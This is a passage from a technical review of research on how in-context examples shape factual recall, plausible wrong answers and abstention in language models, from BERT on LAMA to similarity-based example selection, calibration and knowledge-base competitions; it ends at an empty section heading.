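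The effect of the phrase is the most relevant here, because it could produce an answer prior before anyone adds an example. The effect ranged from nothing for some relations to about 50 points for membership in an organization. Elazar and colleagues also say that guessing from such statistics is reasonable when the training text does not contain the fact. A model that had never read where Enrico Fermi was born would do well to guess an Italian city. They object to such guessing in their tests because the facts came from Wikipedia, which the models had trained on.

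### Ten examples per question

Cao and colleagues then tested whether examples help BERT recall facts. For each LAMA question, they drew ten solved cases at random and placed them before it. None of the ten contained the correct answer, so BERT could not score by copying. Precision rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. With the examples, BERT correctly answered 11.81% of the questions after getting them wrong without examples. It also got 5.94% of the questions wrong after answering them correctly without examples, which is about one in five of its original correct answers.

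There are two ways in which examples could produce such a gain. They could help BERT to pick out the correct city from all the cities it considers, or they could merely lead it to answer with a city. The researchers separated these by ranking the correct answer twice. Suppose that a violinist died in Szeged and the model's candidates, from most to least probable, are:

```
Before examples: 1931, hospital, Vienna, Budapest, Szeged
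After examples:  Vienna, Budapest, Szeged, 1931, hospital
```

Szeged's overall rank improves from fifth to third, but its rank among the cities, which Cao and colleagues call the in-type rank, stays third. The examples have moved all the cities up without making the model better at choosing between them.

The results for BERT were close to this pattern. The examples taught it what type of answer to give, but almost nothing about which answer was true. Among candidates of its own type, the correct answer rose in rank in 33.05% of the questions, stayed in place in 35.47% and fell in 31.47%. The mean reciprocal rank within the type, which is the average of 1 divided by the correct answer's rank, rose only from 0.491 to 0.494.

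The examples did affect the choice of city. The correct answer's in-type rank changed in nearly two-thirds of the questions, but it worsened about as often as it improved. Because the correct answer never appeared in the examples, any tendency to favor cities from the examples would have lowered its rank. The even balance suggests that this tendency was weak or that something else offset it. Randomly chosen examples are a mild test of the tendency, since examples similar to the question would be more likely to repeat an answer. The study did not count how many wrong answers came from the examples, which would have separated copying and frequency from the other leaks the theory describes.

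### From odd answers to believable ones

Cao and colleagues defined the right type using Wikidata's hierarchy of categories, in which, for example, Chicago is a big city and a big city is a city. For each relation, they chose the narrowest category that covered more than 80% of the correct answers. They then reported how the examples changed the percentages of correct answers and of answers of the right type. The table shows these changes in percentage points for seven of the 41 relations. The last column shows how often BERT's new answer was still of the right type when adding examples changed its answer from right to wrong.

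| Relation | Correct answers | Answers of the right type | Newly wrong answers of the right type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country of citizenship | +43.4 | +84.2 | too few cases |
| Work location | +26.1 | +70.6 | 100% |
| Musical instrument | +17.1 | +55.8 | 75% |
| Employer | +12.0 | +99.2 | too few cases |
| Place of death | +1.3 | +16.4 | 100% |
| Place of birth | −6.3 | +4.3 | 100% |
| Member of | −14.7 | +16.5 | 98% |

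The last column shows plausible false answers. BERT named the right city of death without examples but a different city after ten examples. The pattern is common beyond these seven relations, with a share of 75% or more in 32 of the 36 relations that had enough cases to calculate one. In 16 of the 41 relations, the examples lowered precision overall.

In the employer row, BERT almost never answered with a business when it had no examples, and nearly always did when it had them. Yet the share of correct answers rose by only 12 points, so roughly seven in eight of the new business answers named the wrong employer. The examples made the errors harder to notice, as the theory predicts.

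The same happened on a smaller scale with places of death. The share of answers that named a city rose by 16 points but the share of correct answers rose by only one, so wrong cities rose by about 15 points. The effect was much larger in RoBERTa, where city answers rose by 95 points and correct answers by 23, so wrong cities rose by about 72 points. (Both calculations assume that nearly all correct answers are cities.) RoBERTa's precision over all relations rose from 23.65% to 29.78%, much like BERT's, so this difference between the models is not visible in the average score.

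BERT also learned a few patterns from the examples besides the type of answer. In relations such as "part of", the subject's name often contains the answer, and Cao and colleagues found that examples could lead BERT to take the answer from the name. This isn't evidence of better recall, because it works for any name that contains its answer, even an invented one.

### A single misleading word

Random examples seldom contain a tempting wrong answer. Kassner and Schütze (2019), in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*, tested the effect of placing one before a question. They took LAMA questions that the larger BERT had answered correctly and began each with what they call a misprime, a wrong word followed by a question mark. BERT correctly gave Moscow as the birthplace of Anatoly Alexine, but it gave Kiev when the question began with "Kiev?".

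The researchers tested four kinds of misprime on questions that BERT had originally answered correctly. The figures below are the percentages it got wrong once the misprime was added. The last column covers 23 relations in which many subjects can share an answer.

| Text before the question | Place of birth | Place of death | 23 other relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random word | 11.7 | 14.8 | 22.1 |
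| The answer to another question about the same relation | 44.7 | 47.1 | 48.3 |
| A wrong answer that BERT already ranked highly | 99.5 | 98.9 | 59.9 |
| The same, followed by 20 neutral sentences | 98.4 | 98.9 | 41.2 |

A random word did limited harm, while a word of the right type made BERT lose about half of its correct answers. When the misprime was a wrong answer that BERT already found plausible, BERT lost nearly all of its correct answers about places of birth and death, even with 20 sentences between the misprime and the query. The theory would predict this order, because a wrong answer that is already almost as probable as the correct one needs only a small increase to overtake it.

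Unlike a full example, a misprime has no subject attached. A complete sentence makes it clearer that the city goes with a different person, which may be why BERT lost only a fifth of its correct answers when given ten full examples. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different questions and different kinds of wrong word.

Losing a correct answer also doesn't prove that BERT had known the fact. The test included questions with names that hinted at the answer, so some of the original answers were probably guesses, and the misprime replaced one guess with another. Kassner and Schütze suspect that BERT was matching the question to similar text and had learned little real knowledge. They found no cutoff on BERT's probabilities that would separate valid answers from invalid ones, and they add that LAMA gives a model no way to abstain. None of the LAMA experiments described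 here can therefore show whether examples discourage abstention.

### Similar tests on generative models

BERT is much smaller than current models, and in these tests it could answer only with single words from its vocabulary. Cao and colleagues left generative models, which they noted seem to work quite differently, for later work. A brief search found no study from 2024 to 2026 that repeated their ranking within types on generative models, but two studies from 2024 repeat parts of the experiment.

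Zhao and colleagues tested several open models on an extended version of LAMA that already excluded the helpful names. It had about 100 differently worded sentences for each relation. The prompts contained either no examples, four examples of random relations, four examples of the same relation in different wordings, or four examples of the same relation in the same wording. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the wordings.

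| Examples | Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) | Llama 3 (8 billion) | Phi-3 small (7 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.9 | 34.3 | 42.6 |
| Random relations | 48.2 | 52.1 | 48.9 |
| Same relation | 62.9 | 68.7 | 63.4 |
| Same relation and wording | 66.2 | 72.7 | 66.1 |

Examples about unrelated matters can teach only the general format, but they still produced much of the gain. Llama 3 gave a one-word answer 16% of the time without examples and 81% of the time with four random ones. Examples of the same relation also show the type of answer expected, and added another 15 to 17 points.

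The researchers then counted a fact as stored if at least one wording of the question led to the correct answer. By this measure, Llama 3 had stored 87.6% of the facts when tested without examples and 86.3% when tested with four examples of the same wording. The examples more than doubled its average score but did not increase the number of facts it could recall. They probably make a typical wording work about as well as the best one. With so many attempts per fact, some correct answers must be lucky guesses, so neither percentage is an exact measure of how many facts the model has stored.

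Their design also allowed a leak that the BERT experiment had excluded. They kept the tested fact out of the examples, but not other facts with the same answer. Four examples about places of death could include someone else who died in the correct city. Part of the gain from using the same relation may therefore come from common answers appearing in the examples, rather than from the type of answer the examples show.

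Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, removed the question wording. They gave models a bare list of subjects and answers, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", from which the models had to infer both the question and the form of the answer. With many examples, four open models produced 61% of the facts, compared with 45% with human-written questions. When the models only had to choose the most probable of 100 listed answers, the gap narrowed to 78% against 71%. Listing the choices removes most of the difficulty of finding the right form, so the smaller gap suggests that much of the gain in free answers came from form. The remaining gap suggests that the examples also made the question clearer, which the BERT results would not lead one to expect.

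An illustration from Wu and colleagues shows when the truth of the examples matters. The physicist Peter Grünberg was born in 1939. Llama 2 gave that year after two sentences of the form "was born in", even when the years were false or the people were unfamiliar to the model. In the bare-list format, it gave 1939 after four true examples, 2007 after four with mostly false years, and 2022 after four with made-up names. Grünberg won the Nobel Prize in 2007, so the model had probably retrieved a fact about him that didn't answer the question. This illustration covers only one fact and one model. In their larger tests, long lists still worked when some of the subjects were unfamiliar, but could still fail when the examples contained false answers.

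### Invented species

None of these benchmarks includes questions about entities that do not exist. In *ALCUNA*, Yin, Huang and Wan (2023) invented 3,554 organisms, each made by taking a real organism, keeping some of its properties, changing or removing others, and adding a few from its relatives. Their introductory example, the alcuna, takes its name and most of its properties from the alpaca and the vicuña. They then asked ChatGPT and three smaller models, Alpaca, Vicuna and ChatGLM, 84,351 questions about these organisms.

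The prompt contained a description of the invented species, so this was not a closed-book test. One group of questions was about properties that distinguish the species from its parent, a real animal, so a model that relied on its memory of the parent would give a believable wrong answer. With a few solved examples in the prompt, ChatGPT answered 64% of this group correctly and the smaller models between 39% and 47%. The smaller models did worse the more an invented species resembled its parent, while ChatGPT was hardly affected. A name that differed from the parent's by one character caused slightly more confusion than a random string.

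The printed prompt includes an instruction to reply "I don't know" if unable to answer. Even so, only 17 to 21% of the responses scored as incorrect were abstentions, and nearly all the others were wrong answers. These were failures to use information in the prompt as well as failures to admit ignorance, so they don't measure how often the same models would invent an answer with no description to read.

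In a further test, Yin and colleagues added a true description of a second, real species to the prompt. ChatGLM's score fell from 41% to 35% with an unrelated species and to 25% with the parent species. Vicuna's fell from 47% to 37% with an unrelated species and to 35% with the parent. For Alpaca, it made no difference which one they added. At least for ChatGLM, describing a close relative was much more harmful than describing an unrelated species. Similarity selection also puts close relatives of the subject into the prompt, but as solved questions rather than descriptions, and it often raises accuracy.

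## Controlled experiments on which examples to show

The best-known evidence that similar examples help with closed-book questions comes from Liu and colleagues. Their method, KATE (kNN-augmented in-context example selection), uses the k solved questions nearest to the new one as examples. It beat random selection on all three closed-book datasets they tried, by 13.0 percentage points on Natural Questions, 9.2 on WebQuestions and 3.2 on TriviaQA.

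These gains depended on the encoder and the pool. The figures above come from an encoder further trained to compare sentence meanings. With a general-purpose encoder, GPT-3 scored 57.5% on TriviaQA, slightly less than the 59.2% it scored with random examples. The researchers also varied the pool for Natural Questions from 1,000 to 70,000 solved questions. As the pool grew, accuracy rose under similarity selection but hardly changed under random selection. They suggest that a larger pool is more likely to contain examples with details that help GPT-3 answer.

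Such a detail can be the answer itself, as with the Mughal Gardens. GPT-3 was asked which city Zeus was the patron god of. After examples similar to the question, it gave the reference answer, Olympia. One of those examples mentioned the statue of Zeus at Olympia. After random examples, it answered Athens.

### How far repeated questions explain the gain

The pool can also contain the test question in slightly different words. Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel (2020), in *Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets*, checked 1,000 test questions from each of the same three sets. Annotators found a training question with the same meaning and answer for 28 to 34% of them. In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only a word or two, like "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" and "who does max voice in a goofy movie".

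They then gave each test question the answer of the nearest training question, without using a language model to answer it. On Natural Questions, the copied answer was right for 69.4% of the questions that had a duplicate. Where the training set contained the right answer only under a different question, copying was right 7.0% of the time on Natural Questions, 11.2% on TriviaQA and 17.1% on WebQuestions. Copying from a merely similar question therefore usually gives a wrong answer. The Budapest prompt is closer to this second case, because its examples are about other people.

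The last column of the table shows roughly how much of KATE's gain over the whole test set the duplicates could explain, in percentage points. The calculation assumes that GPT-3 with random examples does as well on questions with duplicates as on the rest, and that with similar examples it matches the copying method of Lewis and colleagues on the questions with duplicates.

| Question set | Random examples | Similar examples | Actual gain | Questions with a duplicate | Gain from copying duplicates |
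|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 28.6% | 41.6% | 13.0 | 32.5% | 13.3 |
| WebQuestions | 41.0% | 50.2% | 9.2 | 27.5% | 10.4 |
| TriviaQA | 59.2% | 62.4% | 3.2 | 33.6% | 7.5 |

Duplicates are common enough to account for the whole gain on every set. This estimate probably overstates the effect of copying, because questions people ask repeatedly are likely to be easier than average. If GPT-3 could already answer 45% of the duplicated Natural Questions, copying would add only about 8 points and leave 5 unexplained. The Melvil Dewey answer also suggests that some of the gain came from better use of what GPT-3 knew. Separate scores for questions with and without duplicates would show how much.

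### Tests from 2025 and 2026

On newer models, the value of similarity depends on the task. *On Theoretical Interpretations of Concept-Based In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that choosing the five most similar examples, by its own measure of similarity, raised accuracy for LLaMA3, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1, regardless of model size. Its benchmarks include MMLU and GPQA, which are multiple-choice exams. The listed options determine the type of answer, so these gains do not show how similar examples would affect a free-form answer about an obscure person.

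Similar examples work less well for problems with worked solutions. *Don't Take Things Out of Context* (2025) compared similar and random examples on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and found that similar ones were not reliably better and in some settings were clearly worse. In tests by Chung and colleagues, similar examples did worse than dissimilar ones on both mathematics problems and questions about detective stories.

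*Topic Coverage-based Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning* (2025) criticizes similarity selection for ignoring what the model has learned. This criticism applies directly to factual recall, which the experiments above do not test. Similarity selection would choose the same five Hungarian musicians for a model that had learned their biographies and for one that had never encountered them.

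### Examples that the model knows or does not know

Lee, Atreya and colleagues (2023), in *Crafting In-context Examples according to LMs' Parametric Knowledge*, tested whether it matters if the model knows the answers in its examples. They suspected that examples with answers the model didn't know might teach it to hallucinate plausible-looking answers. Their main models were Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters and GPT-3.5, both now several generations old.

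The questions had several correct answers each, which made it possible for a model to know half of them. AmbigQA consists of ambiguous questions from Natural Questions. QAMPARI asks for lists, such as the films that someone wrote, and QUEST asks for the members of categories such as "Mary Stewart novels". To score a list of answers, the researchers used F1, which combines two proportions:

```
precision = share of the model's answers that are correct
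recall    = share of the reference answers that the model gives
F1        = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)
```

They first asked the model the training questions, then built sets of five examples based on how well it answered. In an "unknown" set, the model had given no correct answer to any of the five questions. In a "half-known" set, it had scored an F1 of about 0.5 on each, and in a "known" set it had answered all five correctly, or as close to that as the data allowed. To control for similarity, they used only questions whose average similarity to the rest of the training set was near the median. They also showed the same five examples before every test question. The table gives F1 on a scale from 0 to 100.

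| Test set and model | Random | Unknown | Half known | Known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA, Llama 2 | 18.0 | 17.2 | 18.5 | 18.3 |
| AmbigQA, GPT-3.5 | 20.0 | 20.3 | 21.6 | 21.3 |
| QAMPARI, Llama 2 | 10.3 | 10.9 | 11.3 | 9.8 |
| QAMPARI, GPT-3.5 | 15.0 | 14.8 | 15.5 | 15.3 |
| QUEST, Llama 2 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 |
| QUEST, GPT-3.5 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.3 | 5.4 |

Half-known examples scored highest in every row, but never beat random ones by more than 1.6 points. Known examples scored higher than unknown ones in four of six comparisons. The exceptions were Llama 2 on QAMPARI, which scored 10.9 with unknown examples and 9.8 with known ones, and GPT-3.5 on QUEST. Llama 2 did slightly better with known examples on QUEST, but on a separate part of that dataset it scored 4.3 with known examples and 4.4 with unknown ones.

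The paper's abstract states that unknown examples lower performance, "potentially as it encourages hallucination". The introduction is more cautious and reports no clear advantage for either known or unknown examples, which the figures support. The figures cannot show whether unknown examples encourage hallucination, because a low F1 can come from false answers, from missing ones or from abstentions, which the study did not count. GPT-3.5 often replied that it had too little information to answer, so the researchers added the instruction "Follow the answers pattern" to prevent this. That instruction may have removed some of the evidence on whether unknown examples discourage abstention.

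### What the answers in an example can change

A second experiment by Lee and colleagues kept the example questions fixed and changed only the correct answer shown for each. For instance, the answer to a question asking who was president of the United States could be a famous president or an obscure one. The researchers ranked the answers by perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a text a higher probability, and showed one answer per example. The lower the perplexity of the answers, the higher Llama 2 scored on all three sets. This is better evidence that familiar examples help, since the questions were identical. But low-perplexity answers are often common ones, so the examples may have made Llama 2 favor common answers as well as helping it recall what it had learned.

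The order of the answers within an example also had an effect, even when the facts were the same. When the researchers sorted the answers alphabetically, Llama 2 imitated the order and gave about 1.5 more answers per question than after randomly ordered lists. The share of correct answers fell from 23.9% to 20.5% on one part of QUEST, from 24.8% to 23.8% on the other, and by just under two percentage points on both parts of QAMPARI.

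These differences are small compared with the effect of similarity. Replacing random examples with five similar ones for each question raised Llama 2's F1 from 17.8 to 20.0 on AmbigQA, from 10.0 to 12.9 on QAMPARI and from 3.5 to 19.9 on QUEST. Much of the gain on QUEST may come from showing the model what kind of thing to list. The similar examples for "Mary Stewart novels" were about other writers' novels, whereas random ones could have been about unrelated categories.

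In one printed case from QAMPARI, similar examples did not prevent an error. The question asked which films Scott Z. Burns wrote. Three of the five examples were also about his films, and gave their years, genres and actors. The model correctly named *Contagion*, *Side Effects* and *The Bourne Ultimatum*, but added *The Bourne Supremacy* and *The Bourne Identity*, which are not among the reference answers. No answer in the examples mentions a Bourne film, so the model did not copy the titles from them. It seems to have added films that it associated with a correct answer.

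### Copying from a near-identical example

The more similar an example is to the question, the more likely a language model is to copy its answer. Lyu, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Z-ICL*, call this the copying effect. They studied it by having a model classify reviews as positive or negative, a task in which it is easy to give an example the wrong label.

Researchers compared correct labels with random ones, first on randomly chosen examples and then on the examples nearest to the test review. With randomly chosen examples, the labels made little difference to GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. With the nearest examples, random labels did much more harm. The model appeared to give more weight to the label of a review that resembled the test review.

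To measure the effect directly, the researchers included the test review among the examples, with either the right or the wrong label. GPT-J repeated the label 90.8% of the time when it was right and 73.9% when it was wrong. The larger GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion parameters, repeated it 94.2% and 81.7% of the time. These percentages come from a scoring method that compares how well the review fits each label, so they may not be exactly the same for models that write out their answers.

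Lyu and colleagues needed to suppress copying because their method, Z-ICL, builds examples from unlabeled text and gives them random labels. They took the sentences most similar to the test input and replaced each with one next to it in the same document, which keeps the subject matter but is less similar to the input. They also used synonyms as labels in the examples, such as "good" in place of "great". On six sets of reviews and social media posts, GPT-J scored 58.5% with the most similar sentences and ordinary labels, and 65.8% with both changes. Random sentences gave 60.7%, so using similar sentences without suppressing copying was slightly worse than choosing sentences at random.

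Synonym labels have no exact counterpart in factual prompts, because another name for Budapest would give the same hint. A developer could more easily increase the distance between the examples and the question, by excluding the closest matches and choosing examples with the same relation but less similar subjects. That would also remove the duplicates that account for much of KATE's gain, so accuracy on the usual test sets would probably fall.

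### Frequent answers and recent answers

*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct count of how often a model answers factual questions by repeating an answer from its examples. The researchers gave a GPT-3 model with 2.7 billion parameters four random examples before each question from LAMA, the benchmark used in the BERT experiments. The model repeated one of the four example answers in 50.2% of its predictions, although one of the four was correct in only 24.7% of cases.

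So at least 25.5% of all predictions were wrong and repeated an example's answer. In a related test with four examples, this model was right on 35.8% of LAMA questions and wrong on about 64%. If the two tests are comparable, at least about 40% of its errors repeated an answer from the examples. Cao and colleagues found little sign of this tendency in their BERT experiment, but BERT is a different kind of model.

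GPT-3 would have repeated some of the examples' answers anyway, because it favors words that are common in its training text. It often answered LAMA questions with "America" when the correct answer was a rarer word. If "America" is also the answer in an example, the repetition only looks like an effect of the example. The position of the examples gives better evidence that they influence the model. GPT-3 gave the first example's answer 8.5 percentage points too often, the second's 8.3, the third's 14.3 and the fourth's 16.1. Word frequency in the training text would not explain why later examples have more influence.

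In sorting film reviews, this recency bias could outweigh the bias toward frequent answers. After three positive examples followed by a negative one, the same model labeled nearly 90% of reviews negative. The two biases favor the same answer in the Budapest prompt. In the varied set, recency bias favors Nesconset, where the last musician in the list died. The counting theory doesn't account for the order of examples, so it wouldn't predict this effect.

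### Correcting for the prompt's bias

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed a way to remove these biases that requires no further solved questions. It has three steps:

1. Keep the examples but replace the subject of the question with something that has no content, as in "N/A was born in".
2. Record the probability that the model gives to each answer. Since there is no subject to know anything about, these probabilities measure the bias of the prompt and the model together.
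3. Ask the real question and divide the probability of each answer by the one recorded in the second step. The answer with the highest ratio wins.

They averaged the results for "N/A", an empty string and a marker for a missing word. For answers that a model generates freely, they found that subtracting the recorded probabilities worked better than dividing by them, and they corrected only the first token.

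In the theory's terms, the second step approximates the answer prior, and dividing by the prior leaves the evidence E. For the half-known violinist who died in Szeged, the prior after the five Budapest examples was 60% for Budapest and 2% for Szeged. The model's evidence favored Szeged by 20 to 1, but Budapest still came out ahead by 60 to 40. Dividing by the prior gives 60/60 = 1 for Budapest and 40/2 = 20 for Szeged, so the correct answer, Szeged, now wins by 20 to 1.

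The correction does not help with Barnabás Köveskáli. The model has no more information about him than about "N/A", except for what it can infer from his name, so every ratio is close to 1. The method still picks the city with the highest ratio, and small accidental differences may decide which city that is. Nearly equal ratios could be a signal to abstain, but the researchers did not test this.

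In their results on LAMA, the correction adds little once a prompt contains examples. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after the correction.

| Examples | GPT-3, 2.7 billion parameters | GPT-3, 175 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14.0 → 22.7 | 23.5 → 30.1 |
| 1 | 29.7 → 31.6 | 48.9 → 49.0 |
| 4 | 35.8 → 37.4 | 62.0 → 61.8 |
| 8 | 42.5 → 42.5 | 63.8 → 63.6 |

On classification tasks, the correction often added 10 points or more, so the method can work. It may have helped less on facts because the bias was useful there. A few answers are right for many LAMA questions, and removing a preference for them would lose some correct guesses while recovering other facts. Most of the remaining errors may also have concerned facts the model had not learned, so the correction could only replace one wrong answer with another. We can't distinguish between these explanations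 from accuracy alone.

### Changing only the names

Similar examples about people differ mainly in the names. In *Robustness of Named Entity Replacements for In-Context Learning*, Goodarzi, Kagita and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of names alone by replacing first names in short reasoning problems where the name has no bearing on the answer. In one case from the paper, Flan-T5-XL, a model with 3 billion parameters, calculated wrongly that a bakery sells 40 loaves in the afternoon. After the researchers changed the men's names in the examples to Douglas, it gave the correct answer, 10.

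The experiments tested hundreds of names in the examples alone, in the question alone and in both. Changing both produced the largest reported gain, 8.0 percentage points on one task, and the largest drop in the paper's summary, 2.7 points. Changing the names in the examples alone had a smaller effect. Some of the variation was also unstable. The worst name for CLUTRR, a set of questions about family relationships, lowered the score by 7.6 points on the validation questions but did not lower it on the test questions.

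Goodarzi and colleagues tested whether the effect could be explained by how common the names were, how many tokens they took up or how low a probability the model assigned them, and found that none of these explained it. Finding no link with how common the names were is slight evidence against the idea that unfamiliar names in the examples are harmful in themselves. But the prompt contained everything needed for the answer, so the experiment does not test whether names influence recall. An equivalent test on facts would be harder to build, since replacing Jenő Hubay with another violinist can make the example false.

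### Errors on facts that the model knows

Other researchers have deliberately used examples to make a model err. In *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024), Simhi, Herzig and colleagues first tested which facts Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters could recall, by sampling five answers to each TriviaQA question. They counted a fact as known if four or five answers were correct and as unknown if none were. They took one to three correct answers to mean that the model was split between several possible answers.

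They kept only the known facts and asked for each one again after three true examples and after three false ones. The false examples gave near-miss answers, such as helium for the element with the symbol H. They labeled a case as a hallucination if the model answered correctly after the true examples but ranked the correct answer lower after the false ones.

This shows that examples can lower the rank of an answer that the model can otherwise produce reliably, but it is weak evidence about ordinary prompts. The false examples and the final question were headed "wrong answer" instead of "answer", so a false reply arguably followed the prompt. The examples in the Budapest prompt, by contrast, are all true, so they give no reason to infer that the author wants falsehoods. The label "hallucination" also covers cases in which the correct answer merely dropped a place in the ranking.

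Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the approach to Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions. They again sorted questions by whether the model consistently answered them correctly when asked directly. They then asked for the known facts in other ways, avoiding manipulative prompts, and looked for errors. All three models made such errors, and different models failed on different facts even when they shared the knowledge.

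To check that the two kinds of error differed, the researchers shifted the models' internal activity in a direction associated with correct answers. This technique, called steering, adds no new facts. It removed up to 22% of the errors on known facts and less than 8% of the errors on unknown ones. This difference supports treating the two kinds of error as distinct, although most errors on known facts remained.

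A better prompt can recover a fact the model has learned, but examples cannot supply a fact it never learned unless one of them contains it. The model's uncertainty does not reliably distinguish the two cases. *HACK* reports that models made high-certainty errors on facts they had learned at rates of 9 to 43%. Having a model abstain when its confidence is low would miss those errors.

Both studies leave out the cases at issue here. The first discarded every question the model did not know and the intermediate group, where, according to the theory, examples should cause the largest loss of correct answers. The second used unknown facts mainly as a contrast. The studies therefore show that a prompt can override what a model knows, but they do not establish what a prompt does when the model does not know the answer.

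### What an average can hide

A developer could accept all of this and still choose similar examples, because they raise accuracy on most closed-book tests. That is a sound decision if the developer only needs as many correct answers as possible and the questions resemble those in the pool.

However, accuracy does not measure every kind of harm. Suppose a hypothetical test has 800 questions about familiar subjects and 200 about unfamiliar ones. With random examples, the model answers 480 of the familiar questions correctly and abstains on 100 of the unfamiliar ones. With similar examples, it answers 560 of the familiar questions correctly and abstains on only 20 of the unfamiliar ones. Accuracy rises from 48% to 56%, but false answers about unfamiliar subjects rise from 100 to 180. Any test that scores false answers and abstentions the same would not show this increase.

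Average scores can hide large differences between groups of questions. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model scored 36.6% on Natural Questions overall. When Lewis and colleagues grouped the questions by overlap with the training questions, the model was right on 77.2% of repeated questions and 9.4% of those whose answers had never occurred in training. They grouped questions by repetition rather than by how much the model had learned about a subject, and they did not vary the examples in a prompt.

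None of the experiments described here compares similar examples with random ones separately for familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and a brief search found no other that does. Lee and colleagues sorted the examples, but not the test questions, by what the model knew. Simhi and her co-authors did sort the test questions, but they varied whether the examples were true, not how similar they were.

The closest evidence comes from *Self-Improving In-Context Learning* (2026), in tasks where meaningless strings of characters replace the facts. On these tasks, choosing examples by similarity works no better than choosing them at random, because the encoder has nothing to match. The paper concludes that similar examples help partly by directing the model toward inputs where its existing knowledge is useful. If so, they should help less as the subjects become less familiar.

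Even if choosing examples by similarity is harmless for meaningless strings, it could still mislead a model about an unfamiliar person. The encoder can't tell what a meaningless string stands for, so the examples it selects are effectively random and their answers will vary. But "City of death of Barnabás Köveskáli" contains a relation and a Hungarian-looking name. An encoder can match both, and the musicians it finds may all have died in Budapest.

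## Closed-book competitions in building knowledge bases

Most experiments on choosing examples use questions that have an answer, but some fields in a knowledge base should be empty. For example, a living person has no city of death, and a private company isn't listed on a stock exchange. Since 2022, a yearly competition has tested how well language models can fill in a knowledge base. It ran as LM-KBC at the International Semantic Web Conference until 2025, and in 2026 it became the shared task of AKBC, a workshop on automated knowledge base construction.

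Each question gives a subject and a relation, and the system has to return every correct answer. In the examples from AKBC (2026), the Dominican Republic shares a land border only with Haiti, Mauritius has no land borders, and the Turing Award has many winners.

In 2023, one track of the competition allowed models of any size and let them use retrieved text. LM-KBC (2025) required every team to use Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and banned both fine-tuning and retrieval. AKBC keeps both bans but lets teams choose their own open-weight models, up to 32 billion parameters in total.

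### How the scoring treats an empty answer

The organizers score replies by precision (the share of the given answers that are correct), recall (the share of the correct answers that the system gives) and F1, which combines the two. They calculate each score per subject and then average across subjects, hence "macro" in the scores' names. Precision is undefined for an empty reply, and recall for an empty reference list, because the formulas then divide by zero. *LM-KBC 2023* (Kalo, Singhania and colleagues, 2023) gives the rules for those cases, and *Knowledge Graph Construction from Pre-Trained Language Models* (Albert-Roulhac, 2026) gives the same rules for 2025. For a city of death, the rules give these scores.

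| Correct answer | Reply | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Szeged | Szeged | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Szeged | Budapest | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Szeged | empty | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| none | empty | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| none | Budapest | 0 | 1 | 0 |

An empty reply always gets a precision of 1, and any reply about a person with no city of death gets a recall of 1, so neither score has its usual meaning. If a system names at most one city per person, 1 minus its average precision is the proportion of all people for whom it named a false city.

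A false city gets an F1 of zero, and so does an empty reply when a city exists. A reply's expected F1 is therefore the probability that it is correct, and an empty reply is correct only when there is no answer. A system that maximizes F1 should name its best guess whenever that guess is more likely to be correct than an empty reply, even if its probability is only 20%. In the invented figures for Barnabás Köveskáli, Budapest had a probability of 29% after the varied set and the empty reply 14%, so the system should name Budapest. The rule Kalai and colleagues proposed would deduct points if that guess was wrong. Kalo and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that precision often matters far more than recall in a knowledge base, and suggested giving more weight to subjects with no answer.

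### ProP and its four fixed examples

*Prompting as Probing* (Alivanistos, Báez Santamaría and colleagues, 2022) describes ProP, the GPT-3 system that won the open track of the first competition. For each of the 12 relations, ProP used the same prompt, with four solved examples, for every subject. The team deliberately included empty answers where a relation allowed them. The prompt for place of death showed an empty list for Barack Obama and Elon Musk, Rome for the composer Ennio Morricone, and Chanhassen for the musician Prince. Half of these answers are empty, which matches the competition's data, where the average person had 0.5 places of death.

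With this prompt, which asks a full question about each person, GPT-3 had an F1 of 0.84 on 50 people. Alivanistos and colleagues conclude that a model must be encouraged to give empty answers, but they did not test the same prompt without empty answers. They compared only two ways of writing an empty answer, as an empty list or as the word "None". Judging by the scores, they apparently used shorter prompts for this comparison, naming just the subject and the relation. "None" raised F1 from 0.59 to 0.77 for parent companies and lowered it from 0.82 to 0.78 for places of death, a difference of two people. Across the five relations that allow empty answers, the average rose only from 0.657 to 0.669. They attribute the improvement to an explicit "None" encouraging the model to leave out answers it is unsure of, although "None" lowered F1 for two of the five relations.

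Some of the published errors resemble the leaks that the theory describes. GPT-3 gave Trinidad and Tobago as a neighbor of Barbados, an island with no land borders. The prompt included Fiji with an empty list, but it also included Dominica, another Caribbean island, with Venezuela as its neighbor. The model may have followed the more similar example. It also listed instruments for three singers who have none in the reference list, including the guitar for two of them. Three of the four examples in the prompt about instruments list the guitar.

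Both patterns may be coincidences, since the guitar is a likely guess for a singer anyway. Alivanistos and colleagues also point out that the reference lists have gaps, so some answers counted as errors could be true. GPT-3 answered that John Coltrane died in New York City, when he died in Huntington on Long Island. This false answer is believable, but it does not come from the examples, which name only Rome and Chanhassen.

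ProP also had GPT-3 judge whether its own answers were true, in a step called fact probing, but this was of little use. On the development set, 60.8% of the answers the step removed were wrong and the rest were right. On the test set, it raised precision from 0.782 to 0.798 but lowered F1 from 0.679 to 0.676.

### Similar examples against a rule

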